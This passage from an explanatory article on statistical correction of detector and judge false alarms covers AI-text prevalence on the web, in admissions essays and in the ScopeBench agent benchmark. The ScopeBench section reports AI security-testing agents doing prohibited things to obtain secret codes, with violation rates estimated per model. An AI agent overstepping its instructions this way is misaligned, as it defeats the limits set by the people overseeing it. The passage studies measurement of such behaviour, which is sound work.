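Binoculars raised more false alarms on short pages than on long ones, while Pangram raised fewer, so length can raise or lower the false alarm rate, as Janga and Zhan also found. The share of AI text that the detectors caught also varied. On benchmarks, the Pangram model caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

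A single correction for the whole web would therefore be badly wrong for some kinds of page. For example, correcting the 28.5% flag rate on older bilingual pages with the English-only false alarm rate would give an estimate that 36% of them were AI-written. Visokay and colleagues instead let the false alarm rate vary with language, length, type of domain and how well linked the domain is. They then weight the corrected estimates by the number of pages of each kind.

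For English pages, the Pangram model has a middle label, "AI-edited", which Visokay and colleagues count as AI. They don't report how many pages were fully AI-generated, so readers can't tell how much the 23.6% depends on this choice. For other languages, they had no labelled examples of edited text and used only two labels. Part of the gap between English-only pages (32.8%) and pages with no English (17.0%) may therefore arise because lightly edited pages are more likely to be counted as AI in English.

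They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of readable text, about 42% of captures over the whole period. If that share also held in August 2026, between 14% and 56% of all captured pages could contain AI text. The upper figure is very unlikely, since many excluded pages contain only menus or login forms. Still, the choice of denominator matters when comparing studies. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. They say this range brackets the Pew Research Center's figure of 10%, but 10% is below the range.

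The larger uncertainty is whether the detectors' error rates have changed since 2022. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the two can't be told apart using unlabelled pages. The main model assumes that the error rates shifted once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of that model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%, while a model with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot that let the false alarm rate drift continuously, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift the researchers allowed, and the data could not distinguish this model from the single-shift model. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% includes none of this uncertainty.

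A second detector can serve as a check, as the abstention rate does, and here its results cast doubt on the estimate. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of AI-involved text on benchmarks, but on recent web pages it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged. Either Binoculars misses far more AI text on the web than on benchmarks, or many of Pangram's flags are wrong. The fitted model attributes most of the gap to the first explanation. That may well be right, but independent evidence from recent pages would make it more credible. The researchers ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 older pages, and it flagged only two. Running it on a similar number of recent pages would have been a useful test, although it comes from the same company as the open model and tends to miss the same texts.

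### Admissions essays

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 to a US master's program in public policy that prohibited the use of AI. They ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector that labels text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and reports its confidence. Their main measure counts an applicant as an AI user if GPTZero labels at least one essay "AI" with high confidence.

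ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so Isley and colleagues treat flags through that year as false alarms. The last column of the next table applies the correction with the 2022 false alarm rate and assumes the detector catches every AI user. If the false alarm rate has not changed since 2022, this gives the lowest prevalence consistent with the 2025 flag rate, apart from sampling error.

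| What counts as AI use | Flagged, 2020 | Flagged, 2022 | Flagged, 2025 | Lowest prevalence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 1.4% | 56.1% | 55% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 4.0% | 4.3% | 71.5% | 70% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 6.8% | 75.6% | 74% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.2% | 0.5% | 45.9% | 46% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 11.9% | 63.0% | 58% |

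Counting "mixed" as AI raises GPTZero's false alarm rate in 2020 nearly sixfold, and Pangram's rate in 2022 from 0.5% to 11.9%. But false alarms explain little of the extra AI use found this way in 2025. With GPTZero at high confidence, the estimate still rises by 15 points after the correction. Most of the difference probably comes from applicants who used AI for only part of an essay, which the program also prohibited. So 55% could be a reasonable estimate for essays written mainly by AI, and 70% for any AI use.

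Whether "mixed" essays are counted as AI can change the direction of the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of individual essays that Pangram labelled "AI" rose from 17.8% to 23.2%, but the share it labelled either "AI" or "mixed" fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. GPTZero's share rose under both definitions. Applicants may have switched from partial to full use of AI, or Pangram may have become worse at recognising partial use as language models changed.

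Isley and colleagues can't estimate how many AI users the detectors miss, which also affects comparisons between groups. GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants in 2025 and 38.6% of domestic ones. The researchers found no sign that false alarm rates differed between the groups in essays written before ChatGPT, but those essays can't show whether GPTZero catches AI use equally well in both groups. The groups could have used AI equally often if GPTZero caught international users about 1.8 times as often as domestic ones, which is possible but seems unlikely.

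Their finding about admission decisions depends much less on the labels. Each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the applicant's other characteristics. With the other detectors and definitions, the difference ranged from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

### An agent benchmark with a judge that flags too much

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to AI agents that do security testing. They gave eight models 30 hacking tasks in which an agent could find a secret code only by doing something the instructions prohibited. Agents submitted the code, and so had certainly broken the rules, in 227 of 1,440 runs. A language-model judge read the other 1,213 runs and reported violations in 331.

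The judge flagged too many runs, so Caldwell and colleagues had an expert check 100 of them, half flagged and half unflagged. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged runs (72%) and found no violations in the other 50. Flagged runs were half of the sample but only 27% of the total, so the researchers reweighted the results. If the sample's rates hold for all the runs, about 93 of the 331 flagged runs and all 882 unflagged runs had no violation. The false alarm rate is then 93 / 975, or 9.5%. Without reweighting, it would have been 14 / 64, or 22%.

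If m is the share of runs with a proven violation and q is the share of the rest that the judge flags, the corrected violation rate is

$$m + (1-m)\,\frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.8, m is 9.4% and q is 22.7%. With s at 100% and f at 9.5%, the correction lowers the violation rate from 30% to 22.6%. It lowers the rate for every model but doesn't change their ranking.

An earlier set of 100 labelled runs gave a false alarm rate of 34.6%. Applying that rate to the new runs would have produced negative estimates for six of the eight models, a clear sign that it didn't fit the new data. Even the 9.5% rate may not suit every model. The judge flagged 9.3% of the unproven runs by Trinity, the most compliant model. Because that is below 9.5%, the correction treats all 16 flags as errors. The expert's sample included runs from every model but was too small to estimate a separate false alarm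 rate for each.

The assumption that the judge catches every violation is also uncertain. Finding none in 50 unflagged runs is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 6% among unflagged runs, or around 50 missed violations in the 882.

The judge could not abstain. In the earlier labelled set, eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two of the five human annotators had also marked as violations. So it seems to label many unclear cases as violations, and the correction then removes the average excess. This is reasonable for estimating a rate, but it doesn't show which flags to distrust. If the judge could label runs "unclear", researchers could send those runs to a person.

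### Labelling a sample from each source

Field data without labels can show that a detector's outputs have changed, but usually not why. A small labelled sample can show the reason if it comes from the same source and includes abstentions. The evaluator draws random items from each kind of output and multiplies the harmful share in each sample by how common that output is.

Suppose that, in the example with 10% harmful transcripts, reviewers label 100 flagged transcripts, 100 abstentions and 300 that the filter called harmless. They find 67, 40 and 1 harmful ones. The estimated prevalence is

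5.48% × 0.67 + 15% × 0.40 + 79.52% × (1/300) = 9.9%,

with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. That is narrower than the 2.7 points from the Rogan–Gladen correction, which used 2,000 labelled transcripts, and it doesn't assume that error rates carry over from another source. If the reviewers skipped the abstentions, they could say only that prevalence was somewhere between about 4% and 19%.

Labelling 500 items for every language may be too expensive. An operator could start with the languages where the filter abstains most, or where the estimates from flags and abstentions differ. If the filter returns no verdicts for a source, the operator needs a plain random sample from that source. For example, Ozaman notes that Turnitin's AI detector supports seven languages and returns no report for any other, including Kazakh.

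People can label harmful transcripts by reading them, but this doesn't work well for AI-written text. When Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, the officers rated an essay that GPTZero had labelled "AI" higher than one it had labelled "human" only about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Text from before 2022 supplies reliable human examples, but measuring how much AI use a detector misses requires texts from people whose AI use was recorded. Visokay and colleagues used one collection of 258 texts that recruited writers produced with current language models, which records how much each model wrote. The open Pangram model detected 94% of these texts and Binoculars detected 34%. Researchers could collect similar texts from applicants or website owners, but would need to repeat this as language models change.
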